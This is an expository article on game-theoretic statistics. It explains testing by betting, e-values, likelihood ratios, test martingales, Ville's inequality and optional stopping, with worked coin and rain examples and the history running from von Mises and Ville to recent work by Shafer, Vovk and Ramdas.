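# Game-theoretic statistics: testing and estimating by betting against probability forecasts

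## Statistical tests, p-values and the idea of testing by betting

In game-theoretic statistics, a statistician tests a probability forecast by betting against it at prices the forecast sets. She starts with one unit of money, usually imaginary, and never risks more than that. The factor by which her money grows measures the evidence against the forecast. The idea goes back to work on gambling and randomness in the 1930s, but most current methods date from after 2017. Statisticians have used p-values, the established alternative, for two hundred years and still use them far more often (Shafer, *What is Game-Theoretic Statistics?*, 2025).

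### Forecasts, bets and tests

A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome of an event not yet observed. For one toss of a coin, a forecast might be "heads with probability 1/2, tails with probability 1/2". The forecast also implies a price for any payoff that depends on the toss. This price is the payoff's expected value, which is the sum of the possible payments, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a ticket that pays 2 euros on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1 euro. A bet is fair when its price equals its expected value, so this ticket is a fair bet at 1 euro. A ticket that pays 1.50 euros on heads and 0.50 euros on tails is also fair at 1 euro. But if the coin really lands heads with probability 3/4, this second ticket pays 1.25 euros on average, and someone who buys it for 1 euro gains 0.25 euros on average.

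In a statistical test, the null hypothesis is the distribution (or set of distributions) being tested, and the alternative is a competing distribution the tester has in mind. Here the null hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the alternative is that it lands heads with probability 3/4. Suppose eight tosses give two heads, then a tail, then five heads. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) uses this data set to make a point about p-values.

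To compute a p-value, the tester first picks a test statistic, which is some number calculated from the data. The number of heads will do. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A fair coin can produce 256 equally likely sequences of eight tosses, and nine of them contain seven or more heads, so the p-value is 9/256, or about 0.035. By a common convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less. (This 0.035 is not the probability that the coin is fair. It is a probability about data, calculated on the assumption that the coin is fair.)

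The false positive rate of a test is the probability that it rejects a true null hypothesis. With eight tosses, the 0.05 convention means rejecting on seven or eight heads, since six heads would give a p-value of about 0.14. A fair coin produces seven or eight heads 3.5% of the time, so the false positive rate here is 3.5%, below the 5% limit.

A likelihood ratio uses the alternative explicitly. It is the probability of the data under the alternative divided by their probability under the null hypothesis. For this sequence, the probability is (3/4)⁷ × 1/4, about 0.033, under the alternative and 1/256, about 0.004, under the null hypothesis, so the ratio is roughly 8.5. One can also compute it toss by toss, multiplying by 3/4 ÷ 1/2 = 1.5 for each head and by 1/4 ÷ 1/2 = 0.5 for each tail. These factors are the two payments on the milder ticket.

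Ramdas and Wang point out that a p-value depends on the plan behind the data. The figure of 0.035 assumes that someone decided beforehand to toss the coin eight times. If the plan was instead to keep tossing until five heads came up in a row, which also happened on the eighth toss, the natural p-value is the probability that a fair coin produces such a run within eight tosses, which is 0.078. The same eight tosses therefore give a p-value below 0.05 under one plan and above it under the other, and the data do not show which plan was used. The likelihood ratio is 8.5 under both plans. It still requires the complete record from the first toss, and if the experimenter dropped some early tails without saying so, no calculation on the remaining data can correct for that.

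### What repeated looks do to a 5% test

The 5% guarantee covers a single test done at a time chosen without regard to the results. Suppose a researcher instead runs the test after each batch of data and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. Each additional test is another chance to reject a true null hypothesis, so the overall probability of doing so can exceed 5%.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave the resulting false positive rates for a trial of two treatments that are really equally good, with equally spaced looks at the data:

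| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

The calculation assumes a normally distributed response with known variance, but Pocock reports broadly similar results for other kinds of response. Ten tests on ten separate data sets would give at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The rate is lower for repeated tests on one growing data set because successive tests share much of their data. It still rises with each test, and a researcher who keeps collecting data and testing is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

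All of this was known before 1978. According to Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, the statistician William Feller noticed in 1940 that researchers on extrasensory perception were collecting data until they got a significant result, and Francis Anscombe named the practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*, trace the numerical work through papers by Peter Armitage and co-authors to a two-page note in which McPherson told clinicians that ten unadjusted looks at the data raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%.

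The classical remedy is to use a stricter threshold at each look. For an overall false-positive rate of 5%, Pocock's threshold is 0.0158 with five looks and 0.0106 with ten. Pocock tried the rule on data from a lymphoma trial, assuming five planned analyses. At the last analysis, 23 of the 67 patients on one drug combination had responded, compared with 31 of the 59 on the other. An ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.04, which would normally count as significant. Under the stricter rule, the result was interesting but inconclusive.

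This works if the researchers fix the number of looks in advance. Most cancer researchers in the 1970s had no such plan. Pocock describes a survey answered by the investigators of 40 trials. In 33 of the trials, they had already analysed results while the trial was running, and of the 38 trials for which they answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Drug regulators endorsed pre-specified designs in 1998. Gluud and Thorlund say adjustment then became normal practice, though they still find it lax in many trials.

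The best-known recent case comes from psychology. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported benefits from "power posing", or holding an expansive posture. Carney later withdrew her support for the finding in a statement that Fortune (2016) dates to 25 September of that year. The statement, reprinted in full in Decision Science News' *Power pose co-author*, describes running subjects in batches of roughly 25, 10, 7 and 5 and checking the effect after each. After exclusions the sample was 42. Carney wrote that at the time this "seemed like saving money". If any of the four checks could have ended the study, the false positive rate was well above 5%, though somewhat below the 13% that Pocock gives for four equally spaced looks, because the later batches were small. Besides peeking, Carney lists other problems, including outcome measures selected because they "worked" and a choice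 between two versions of a test, with p-values of 0.052 and 0.05, in which the team reported the smaller. She changed her mind because later studies failed to find the effect.

Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted that they had decided whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. That figure counts everyone who had ever done this, so it doesn't measure how many published results were affected. Many of these psychologists probably saw nothing wrong with the practice. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* observes that researchers often regard adding participants and testing again as a legitimate way to increase power, the probability of detecting a real effect.

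*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites simulations in which looking at the data five times raises the false positive rate to 14.3%, but adds that the extra looks also make a test more likely to detect a real effect. The net damage to a field therefore depends on how often its researchers test effects that exist. Collecting more data when the first batch is ambiguous is sensible, and the error is to still report the result as coming from a 5% test. Ramdas and colleagues argue on these grounds that statisticians should do more than disapprove of peeking, and should give researchers measures of evidence that stay valid however often anyone looks at the data. Jordan writes in his *Foreword* to a magazine issue on such methods that the p-value suits an experiment with a fixed sample size and one final decision, while the betting approach suits a stream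 of data where one may decide at any time and revise the decision later.

### From von Mises to e-values

The link between randomness and betting is older than the worry about peeking. In 1919 the applied mathematician Richard von Mises asked how mathematics could describe a single random sequence, such as an endless record of coin tosses. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009) describes his answer. In a random sequence, which he called a "collective", the proportion of heads must approach a limit. That limit must also be the same in any infinite subsequence selected by a rule that uses only earlier tosses. The sequence heads, tails, repeated forever, meets the first requirement with a limit of 1/2. It fails the second because a rule that selects every other toss, starting with the first, selects only heads. A gambler who bet on heads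 at only those tosses would always win. Von Mises understood the second requirement as a ban on gambling systems.

Abraham Wald, then a young mathematician in Vienna, showed in 1936 and 1937 that such sequences exist if one considers only a countable list of selection rules. Jean Ville, a French student who attended the same Vienna seminar, thought the ban too weak, because choosing when to bet is a rather limited gambling system. For any countable list of selection rules, some sequence satisfies all of them even though its proportion of heads approaches 1/2 from above without ever falling below it. A fair coin has probability zero of producing such a sequence, because its running proportion of heads should keep crossing 1/2.

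Ville therefore gave the gambler more freedom. She could vary the size of her bet and the side she backed, provided she started with one unit of capital and never staked more than she had. Ville showed that for any pattern to which the fair-coin forecast gives probability zero, some such strategy makes the gambler's capital grow without bound if the pattern occurs. He announced the result in 1936 and published the full theory in his thesis of 1939. He called the record of her capital a martingale, an old casino word for a betting system. Shafer and Vovk (2018), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, treat this result as the refutation of von Mises's claim that collectives could serve as a foundation for probability.

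Few people absorbed Ville's theory. Von Mises admitted that he did not understand it, and Bienvenu and colleagues find that by the 1950s even philosophers had lost sight of it. But the American mathematician Joseph Doob saw the value of martingales and made them a central tool of probability theory, within the standard framework, which treats probability as a kind of measure, like length or area.

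Statisticians reached the same mathematics by a different route. In the 1940s Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio after every observation and stops when the ratio becomes large enough or small enough. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) points out that this was implicitly a martingale method, and that Wald had to derive many of his results from scratch because he lacked the general language. He had taken part in the debate over collectives, but he seems never to have mentioned Ville's work. From the 1960s Herbert Robbins and his collaborators, including Donald Darling, used nonnegative processes of this kind to build tests and interval estimates that remain valid at all times. Ramdas and colleagues describe this line of work as a small niche until around 2017.

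In 1993 Vladimir Vovk revived the betting interpretation, arguing that a high value of the capital should be treated as evidence in its own right. Glenn Shafer and Vovk then wrote two books, in 2001 and 2019, that rebuild much of probability theory as a game between a forecaster, a bettor and a player who announces outcomes. The books do not cover most of the practical statistics. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* lists interval estimates and efficiently computable betting strategies among the topics they did not explore.

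Most hypotheses in practice are composite, meaning that they contain many distributions. An example is "the probability of heads is at most 1/2". A bet against a composite hypothesis must not be favourable under any of the distributions it contains. Ramdas and colleagues say there was no general theory for such cases before 2017, when several proposals appeared almost at once. Shafer credits the simpler concept that emerged in the late 2010s to four groups: Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen; Steven Howard, Aaditya Ramdas and co-authors; Larry Wasserman, Ramdas and Sivaraman Balakrishnan; and Vovk with Ruodu Wang. Vovk and Wang named it the "e-value" in 2019. Shafer calls it a "betting score".

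To test a forecast by betting, a statistician chooses a payoff before the outcome is known. The payoff depends on the outcome and can never be negative, and she buys it at its expected value under the forecast. She then divides what she receives by what she paid and counts the resulting factor as evidence against the forecast. Someone who bought the milder ticket on each of the eight tosses above, reinvesting everything each time, would have turned 1 euro into about 8.50. Shafer mentions one convention under which a factor of 4 is serious evidence and 10 is strong, but he insists that treating large factors as discrediting the forecast is a principle the statistician adopts, not a theorem. It can be proved, though, that if the forecast is right, the bettor's capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, however many times she checks it.

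## What a single bet against a probability distribution measures

A bet against a probability distribution P is, as before, a nonnegative payoff that someone chooses in advance and buys at its expected value under P. Write S(y) for the amount it pays if the outcome is y, and set the price at 1 euro, so that the values of S(y)P(y) add up to 1. The e-value is then S(y) itself. (Ramdas and Wang also allow expected values below 1, which amounts to letting the bettor pay more than the fair price.)

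Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a dry day, 30% of light rain and 20% of heavy rain, and a bettor suspects that the chance of heavy rain is higher. She picks a bet that pays 0.40 euros for a dry day, 1 euro for light rain and 2.50 euros for heavy rain. At the forecaster's probabilities, this bet costs 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.50 = 1 euro. If it rains heavily, her e-value is 2.5.

### Every bet is a likelihood ratio

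The three terms in the price of the rain bet are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. They add up to 1, so they form a second probability distribution for the weather, with heavy rain at 50%. Shafer (2021), in *Testing by betting*, calls this distribution the implied alternative.

The same thing works for any bet. Define Q(y) = S(y)P(y). No value of Q is negative, and the values sum to 1 because their sum is the price of the bet, so Q is a probability distribution. If P gives every outcome some probability, dividing by P(y) yields

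S(y) = Q(y)/P(y),

which is the likelihood ratio of Q to P. Conversely, start from any distribution Q and let S = Q/P. This payoff is never negative, and its expected value under P is the sum of (Q(y)/P(y)) × P(y), which is the sum of Q(y), or 1. So every likelihood ratio is also a bet. For measurements on a continuous scale, probability densities replace the probabilities.

An e-value of 2.5 therefore means that the outcome was 2.5 times as probable under the implied alternative as under the forecast. The milder of the two coin tickets described earlier implies a coin that lands heads three times in four, and the ticket that pays 2 euros or nothing implies a coin that always lands heads.

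The bettor doesn't have to believe in Q, or even to have thought of it. She may choose her payoffs on a hunch or a whim, and they will still imply some alternative. Q is the hypothesis under which her bet is the best one available, in the sense that no other bet has a higher expected logarithm under Q. (The logarithm matters because the results of successive bets multiply.)

### What the bettor can hope for

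Before betting, it is worth asking how large an e-value the bet could reasonably produce. Shafer's answer is the implied target,

exp(E_Q ln S).

Averaging the logarithm of the payoff using the probabilities in Q, then exponentiating, gives the target. For the rain bet, the average is 0.2 × ln 0.4 + 0.3 × ln 1 + 0.5 × ln 2.5, or about 0.275, so the target is about 1.32. One day's weather will therefore probably provide little evidence against the forecast, even if the bettor has the probabilities exactly right. Her expected payoff in euros is higher, at 1.63, because an ordinary average gives more weight to the large payoff on a day of heavy rain.

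The target is never below 1, and it equals 1 only when Q and P are the same. It depends only on P and S, because E_Q(ln S) = E_P(S ln S).

The implied target corresponds to power in conventional testing, which is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis if a particular alternative is true. Power depends on a significance level and an alternative, and a researcher who reports only a p-value can avoid naming either. Anyone who knows the bet, however, can calculate its implied target. Shafer expects that referees and editors would demand it if bets became a standard way of testing. If the alternative is plausible and the target is high, a journal would also have grounds to accept a study before the results are in, since even a low e-value would be informative.

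In the published discussion of Shafer's paper, the statistician Christian Hennig said the implied alternative was useful for understanding tests but too sophisticated for communicating their results. He also feared that readers would wrongly conclude that the specific alternative was true. Shafer replied that newspapers need only the e-value, and that researchers would find a bet and its target less confusing than the usual significance level, p-value and power.

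### An ordinary test is an all-or-nothing bet

To test P at significance level α, a statistician chooses a set of outcomes with total probability α under P, called the rejection region, and rejects P if the outcome falls in it. This test is equivalent to a bet that pays 1/α if the outcome falls in the region and nothing otherwise. The price is α × 1/α = 1, as required. At the 5% level, the bettor either multiplies her money by 20 or loses all of it.

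The implied alternative of such a bet gives the rejection region probability 1, a hypothesis that people would rarely defend. The bet's implied target is 1/α whatever the experiment, so it doesn't measure the quality of the study.

All-or-nothing bets are still the best choice when the statistician has a serious alternative Q and cares only about the probability, under Q, that her bet pays at least 1/α. She can alter any bet S to pay exactly 1/α wherever S paid at least that much, and nothing elsewhere. The altered bet reaches 1/α just as often as S. It never pays more than S, so it costs at most 1, and she can spend any money she saves on enlarging the winning region.

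It remains to choose the region. Including an outcome y uses up P(y) of the permitted total α and adds Q(y) to the chance of winning, so she should include the outcomes with the largest Q(y)/P(y) first. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proposed choosing rejection regions this way in 1928. (With discrete outcomes it may be impossible to hit α exactly.)

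Shafer accepts this goal when nobody will test the hypothesis again, as when a factory must either sell a part or send it back for rework. But scientists often expect further tests of the same hypothesis, and a bettor who has lost everything has nothing left to bet in the next test.

A p-value is the smallest α at which the test would have rejected. The statistician learns that α only from the data, so the p-value is not the result of an all-or-nothing bet. With a p-value of 0.01, she could have multiplied her money by 100 if she had known the outcome in advance, but Shafer calls it cheating to claim that factor afterwards. The factor 1/p also has infinite expected value under P, whereas the factor from a fair bet has expected value 1.

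### Three examples

Shafer compares the measures in three cases. In all of them, the null hypothesis P is that a measurement y comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The alternative Q has the same standard deviation but a different mean m. Dividing one density by the other gives

S(y) = exp(m(2y − m)/200),

and the implied target is exp(m²/200). The e-value is above 1 exactly when y is closer to m than to 0. The Neyman–Pearson test at the 5% level rejects P when y exceeds 16.445, for any positive m.

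| Mean under Q | Outcome y | P-value | Power of the 5% test | Payoff of the 5% test as a bet | Implied target | E-value of Q/P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.00135 | 6% | 20 | 1.005 | 1.34 |
| 37 | 16.5 | 0.0495 | 98% | 20 | 939 | 0.477 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.31 | 64% | 0 | 7.39 | 0.368 |

In the first case, the effect is small and the measurement is noisy. Power of 6% and a target of 1.005 both show in advance that the study can hardly distinguish a mean of 1 from a mean of 0. The outcome of 30 then gives a tiny p-value, and the 5% test rejects a mean of 0. Shafer considers both results misleading because they appear to favour Q, while the e-value of 1.34 shows that the study achieved very little.

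That is right as a comparison of Q with P. But an outcome of 30 is also 2.9 standard deviations above the mean under Q, so it fits neither hypothesis. A bet with an alternative mean of 20 would have paid about 55. The e-value is only 1.34 because the two hypotheses are nearly identical, so it doesn't show that P describes the data well. The p-value does detect the poor fit. Hennig's objection applies here. He says that all three examples rely on unrealistically precise alternatives, whereas an ordinary test addresses every alternative that makes the rejection region more likely.

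The second case is more damaging to conventional testing. The study distinguishes a mean of 37 from a mean of 0 very well, and the outcome, 16.5, is just inside the rejection region. The p-value is just under 0.05, and the all-or-nothing bet pays 20. But 16.5 is closer to 0 than to 37, so the likelihood-ratio bet loses more than half its money, and the evidence slightly favours the null hypothesis over Q. Among normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the best-fitting alternative has a mean of 16.5. Even a bet on that alternative would have paid only 3.9, and nobody could have known to choose it before seeing the outcome.

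This gap between the two bets is general. When a Neyman–Pearson test only just rejects, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/α and can be far lower. The all-or-nothing bet pays 20 whether the outcome is at the edge of the rejection region or deep inside it, but it reaches 20 more often than the likelihood-ratio bet does. If the mean is 37, it does so 98% of the time, while the likelihood-ratio bet, which needs an outcome of about 26.6 or more, does so about 85% of the time.

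The second case also shows that the target is only a rough guide to the e-value. The target is 939, but if Q is true, the e-value falls between about 23 and 38,000 roughly two-thirds of the time.

In the third case, the p-value of 0.31 permits no conclusion, and the 5% test doesn't reject. The likelihood-ratio bet returns 0.368, which favours P over Q by a factor of 2.7. Shafer thinks this is too weak to merit attention, so in practice the verdicts agree. He still sees an advantage in a number that shows whether the data favour P or Q, because researchers who have put great effort into a study are tempted to read something into a middling p-value. He concedes that betting wouldn't change an expert statistician's conclusion in any of the three cases, but claims that it helps in explaining the conclusion to others.

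### From a large win to doubt about the forecast

If P is correct, a bet pays 1/α or more with probability at most α by Markov's inequality, since otherwise those payments alone would make its expected value greater than 1.

The theorem describes what happens when P is correct. If the bet pays 20, the theorem doesn't prove that P is wrong or give a probability that it is. Treating the payoff as evidence against P relies on a principle, which is not a theorem, that a large e-value discredits the hypothesis if the statistician chose the bet in advance. Shafer extends this principle to successive bets, where a larger final capital discredits the forecaster more.

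Ordinary tests also depend on a principle of this kind. In *Comment on Glenn Shafer's “Testing by betting”*, Vovk (2020) identifies it as Cournot's principle: we do not expect an event with a small probability to happen. On its own, this principle only lets us reject P or find no evidence against it. Vovk describes p-values and e-values as two ways of making that yes-or-no verdict a matter of degree, and thinks they should complement each other.

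Cournot's principle is awkward because improbable things happen constantly. Any particular record of 100 coin tosses, for example, was extremely improbable beforehand. Statisticians deal with this by applying the principle only to simple events specified in advance. In his reply to the discussion, Shafer proposes taking the betting principle as basic instead. The need for advance specification is then obvious, because nobody can make a bet without declaring it. He also thinks the public can understand the betting principle more easily and will readily remember that a gambler may have been lucky.

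But declaring the bet in advance may not be enough. In 2025 Shafer added that a large e-value should be taken seriously only if it rests on plausible alternatives that the statistician had good reason to consider. Otherwise others can dismiss it as a lucky guess or a likely mistake. This is stricter than his earlier remark that a bettor may choose on a whim. The two positions are consistent if a bet made on a whim can be valid without being persuasive to others.

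A large win can also count against P without supporting the implied alternative. Shafer's example is a bet on how many tosses a coin needs to produce its first head. Under P the coin is fair, and under Q it lands heads one time in ten. If the first head comes on the tenth toss, the e-value equals the implied target, about 40, and the result fits Q well. If it comes on the hundredth toss, the e-value exceeds 3 × 10²⁴, but the probability of 99 straight tails under Q is only about 3 in 100,000, so the bettor should doubt Q as well as P.

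*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes a test whose alternative nobody would believe. Researchers found in 2005 that ordinary file compression could substantially shorten the output of standard random number generators. A fair coin gives every string of n bits the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ, and no compression code can shorten more than a small share of those strings. If a program shortens the string by k bits, 2ᵏ is an e-value against the fair-coin hypothesis. Saving 20 bits would give an e-value of about a million, which is strong evidence that the bits are not random, but no one would conclude that they came from the distribution implied by a zip program.

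### How large is large, and what a small e-value means

Statisticians have no agreed threshold. Shafer suggested in 2021 that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention and that a factor of 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, borrow a rule of thumb from the physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys:

| E-value | Jeffreys's description |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Supports the null hypothesis |
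| 1 to 3.16 | Evidence against it worth no more than a bare mention |
| 3.16 to 10 | Substantial evidence against it |
| 10 to 31.6 | Strong |
| 31.6 to 100 | Very strong |
| Above 100 | Decisive |

Jeffreys devised the scale for Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data after averaging over the distributions each one contains. Vovk notes that Bayes factors and e-values essentially coincide when the null hypothesis is a single distribution. By Jeffreys's reckoning, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of only about 3.16, so an e-value of 20 is much stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.05.

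These labels are conventions. *How to Measure Evidence and Its Strength* (2023) finds no good argument for Jeffreys's scale and argues that no universal scale exists, because the same Bayes factor can represent different strengths of evidence in different problems. An e-value can be read as a likelihood ratio in every problem, but whether a factor of 10 should change anyone's mind depends on the forecast and the alternative.

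The first row of the table is the most doubtful, because a bettor can lose money by choosing a poor bet. If the day turns out dry, the bettor on heavy rain gets back 0.40 euros. The forecast did better than her alternative, since it gave a dry day 2.5 times the probability. But if 90% of days are really dry, the forecast of 50% is badly wrong, and she will still usually lose because she bet on heavy rain. Shafer says that when a bettor had no serious alternative in mind, the lesson of a low e-value is to try a rather different bet next time.

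Chugg and colleagues give the extreme case of a bet that pays 1 whatever happens. The bet is valid, but it can never produce evidence against any hypothesis, however false. They accept that a small e-value can support the null hypothesis, but only if its reciprocal is a valid e-value for testing the alternative and the alternative is a genuine hypothesis about the world. A likelihood ratio between two distributions meets the first condition. Even when both conditions hold, the evidence favours the null hypothesis only over that particular alternative.

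The choice of what to bet on also matters. Frank Coolen, another discussant of Shafer's paper, imagined an alternative with the same mean as P but a larger variance. If the data are widely spread around that mean, a bet on their average will probably favour P, while a bet on the individual observations will probably favour the alternative.

### Too many bets to choose from

Philip Dawid, who opened the discussion of Shafer's paper at the Royal Statistical Society, liked the approach but saw a difficulty in choosing the bet. The statistician has far more options than in a conventional test, where she must already choose one rejection region among many, because she can bet on any rejection region or buy any other nonnegative payoff with the right price. She can use the likelihood ratio as her bet if she has a serious alternative Q, but otherwise she has what Dawid called "an embarrassment of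 riches". He asked whether she could place several bets at once and report the largest e-value, perhaps with some adjustment.

Shafer answered that she could. The maximum of several bets generally has an expected value above 1, so she would have to scale it down or otherwise transform it to bring that back to 1. He thought it easier and usually better to average the bets. Any weighted average of bets is itself a bet, regardless of how their payoffs depend on one another, and its implied alternative is the same weighted average of their implied alternatives.

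Suppose, in the normal example, that the statistician suspects a shift of 20 but doesn't know its direction. She puts half her money on a mean of 20 and half on a mean of −20. If y is 30, the first bet multiplies its stake by 54.6 and the second loses almost everything, so the average is 27.3, half of what she would have gotten by betting everything on 20. If she instead reported the larger of the two multipliers, she would have to divide it by its expected value under P, about 1.95, which would give 27.9. The two methods nearly agree here, but averaging doesn't require calculating that expected value.

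Averaging deals with the bets that the statistician has thought of, but she still has to decide which bets to include and how to weight them, so Dawid's difficulty partly remains. She can't avoid it by averaging all computable bets. Ville considered this and noted that nobody could compute the average.

Judith ter Schure, an applied statistician, suggested in the same discussion that researchers should bet on the effects they would be least willing to miss, even if other effects are more likely. A medical researcher might aim her bet at the smallest benefit that would matter to patients and accept that it will do poorly if the true benefit is smaller. Shafer added that a bettor can do this without specifying a full alternative. She chooses a bounded, nonnegative statistic T that tends to be large when P is wrong in the way that concerns her, and bets on T divided by its expected value under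 P.

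## Repeated bets and the freedom to stop

A bettor who faces a sequence of outcomes can bet on each one in turn, staking whatever the earlier bets have left her. Her e-values then multiply. Suppose she suspects that a supposedly fair coin lands heads only one time in ten. Dividing her probabilities by those of the fair coin gives her payoffs. A tail multiplies her capital by 0.9/0.5 = 9/5, and a head multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 1/5. The bet is fair, since 1/2 × 9/5 + 1/2 × 1/5 = 1. In an example from Shafer, she bets this way until the first head, which comes on the tenth toss:

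| Toss | Result | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tail | 1.80 |
| 2 | Tail | 3.24 |
| 3 | Tail | 5.83 |
| 4 | Tail | 10.50 |
| 5 | Tail | 18.90 |
| 6 | Tail | 34.01 |
| 7 | Tail | 61.22 |
| 8 | Tail | 110.20 |
| 9 | Tail | 198.36 |
| 10 | Head | 39.67 |

The final 39.67 is the e-value of about 40 that she would have earned from the single bet, described earlier, on how many tosses the first head would take. A bettor can split any bet on a whole sequence into successive bets on single outcomes in this way. After each outcome, the fair price of the original bet is its expected payoff given the outcomes so far, and a bettor who starts with 1 can trade so that her capital always equals that price.

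A test martingale is the bettor's capital over time when she starts with 1, bets at fair prices and can never go below 0. Prices are fair when, whatever has happened so far, her expected capital after the next round equals her current capital. If some prices are worse than fair, her expected capital can be lower, and the process is a test supermartingale, but the guarantees below still hold. When the null hypothesis is a single distribution, a test martingale is always a running likelihood ratio.

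The bettor doesn't have to make the same bet every time. *Game-theoretic statistics & sequential anytime-valid inference (SAVI)* (Ramdas, 2025) describes a game in which Leila Wehbe tried to tell espresso poured into milk from milk poured into espresso. She staked 20% of her initial capital of 1 on the first round and lost, which left 0.80. She then staked 40% of that and won, which brought her to 1.12. If she was only guessing, each round was a fair bet whatever she staked, as long as she chose the stake before learning the answer.

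Without the rule against going below 0, a gambler could almost certainly come out ahead even with a fair coin. He could stake 1 euro on heads, double his stake after every loss, and stop at his first win, 1 euro ahead. But after ten straight losses he would owe 1,023 euros. If he has only 1 euro and can't borrow, he has to stop after the first loss.

### Ville's inequality

Let M_t be the bettor's capital after round t, and suppose the null hypothesis P is true. Ville's inequality states that, for any α between 0 and 1,

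P(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

To prove it, change her strategy in one respect: as soon as her capital reaches 1/α or more, she stops betting and keeps the money. She makes this decision using only outcomes she has already seen, so her bets remain fair and her new capital is also a test martingale. Its expected value after n rounds is therefore 1. If the original capital reached 1/α by round n, the new capital is at least 1/α at that point, and otherwise it is at least 0. Hence

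1 ≥ (1/α) × P(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t ≤ n),

and the probability on the right is at most α. This holds for every n. As n grows, these probabilities rise towards the probability of ever reaching 1/α, so that can't exceed α either.

Markov's inequality gives the same bound for a single bet. Ville's inequality gives it for all rounds at once, so a researcher can check her capital after every observation. A 5% bound covers all these checks, unlike the 5% risk of an ordinary test. If the null hypothesis is true, she also has at most a 5% chance, from any later point, of ever multiplying her current capital by 20.

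The true probability is usually somewhat below α. Suppose the bettor in Shafer's example keeps betting on the same terms after heads as well as tails. Direct calculation gives a probability of about 3.5%, below the 5% bound, that her capital reaches 20 or more if the coin is fair. The difference comes from overshoot. A sixth straight tail takes her from 18.90 to 34.01, but the proof uses only the fact that she has at least 20. If her capital moved continuously, it would reach 20 exactly, and the inequality could be an equality. Ramdas and colleagues consider overshoot a minor effect in practice, though it is noticeable here because a single tail raises her capital by 80%.

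Ville also proved that, conversely, if an event has probability below α under P, some test martingale exceeds 1/α whenever the event happens. This is easy to see when the event is settled by a known round, because the bettor can buy a payoff that equals 1 divided by the event's probability if the event happens and zero otherwise. Together with the inequality, this means that any improbable event a statistician names in advance as grounds for doubting P can be turned into a bet against P.

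### Stopping with a plan, and without one

A stopping rule determines, from what the researcher has seen so far, whether she stops now. If her capital is a test martingale, the optional stopping theorem, usually credited to Doob, implies that under the null hypothesis its expected value when she stops is at most 1, whichever stopping rule she follows. Her final capital is therefore an e-value. For processes that can go negative, the theorem needs extra conditions on the rule, as the doubling system shows.

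If she chose both the bets and the rule beforehand, she needs nothing more. A p-value depends on the plan behind the data, including what the researcher would have done with data that never arrived.

Ramdas and Wang illustrate this with Bob, a data scientist who always planned to collect 10,000 observations, does so, and gets a p-value of 0.04. His boss, Alice, learns that he looked at the data after 5,000 observations and asks what he would have done if more than 4,800 of them had been tails. He says he would have stopped. His sample size was therefore never fixed, and the p-value of 0.04 is incorrect. The error is tiny here because a fair coin would almost never produce that many tails. But Bob's p-value still depends on his answer to a hypothetical question, unlike the capital from a series of bets.

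In practice, researchers also stop because money runs out, a colleague loses interest or the results look good enough, and often nobody writes down the reason. This matters for some claims, but the claim that capital reached 20 is valid whatever the reason. Ville's inequality covers all rounds together, so researchers can choose which round to report in any way, even with knowledge of later outcomes.

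The claim that the reported capital is an e-value also requires that whoever decided to stop used only information relative to which the next bets were still fair. Stopping because the money ran out usually meets this condition, since an empty bank account doesn't help predict the next toss. But suppose an assistant sees each toss before the bettor does and ends the experiment just before the first head. The reported capital is then 1 with probability 1/2, 1.8 with probability 1/4, 3.24 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected value under a fair coin is 5.

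The same problem can arise without cheating. For some hypotheses, the bettor can find useful fair bets only by using a summary of each outcome and ignoring the rest. Her bets are fair given the summaries. If a colleague who has seen the full data tells her when to stop, the optional stopping theorem no longer applies, because the ignored details may help predict the next summary. Probabilists call the information available at each time a filtration, and a test martingale is a martingale relative to a particular filtration.

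Having a separate e-value for each sample size does not make it valid to stop at any time. The ordinary 5% test is an all-or-nothing bet that pays 20 times the stake if the test rejects, and it is valid at any sample size fixed in advance. But a researcher who keeps testing until the test rejects will report 20 every time, even when the null hypothesis is true. This happens because each test is a new bet with new money, whereas a test martingale tracks a single stake carried through all the rounds.

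### Continuing with a new experiment

The term "optional stopping" dates from 1938, when the mathematician Joseph Greenwood sought a way to adjust for it in the extrasensory-perception research that Feller later criticised. Shafer (2023), in *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting*, traces the term "optional continuation" to Allard Hendriksen's 2017 master's thesis at Leiden. He uses it for deciding, after seeing some data, whether and how to collect more, possibly through experiments nobody had thought of at the start. Scientists have long worked this way. R. A. Fisher wrote in 1952 that a research unit expects to "follow up our more promising results".

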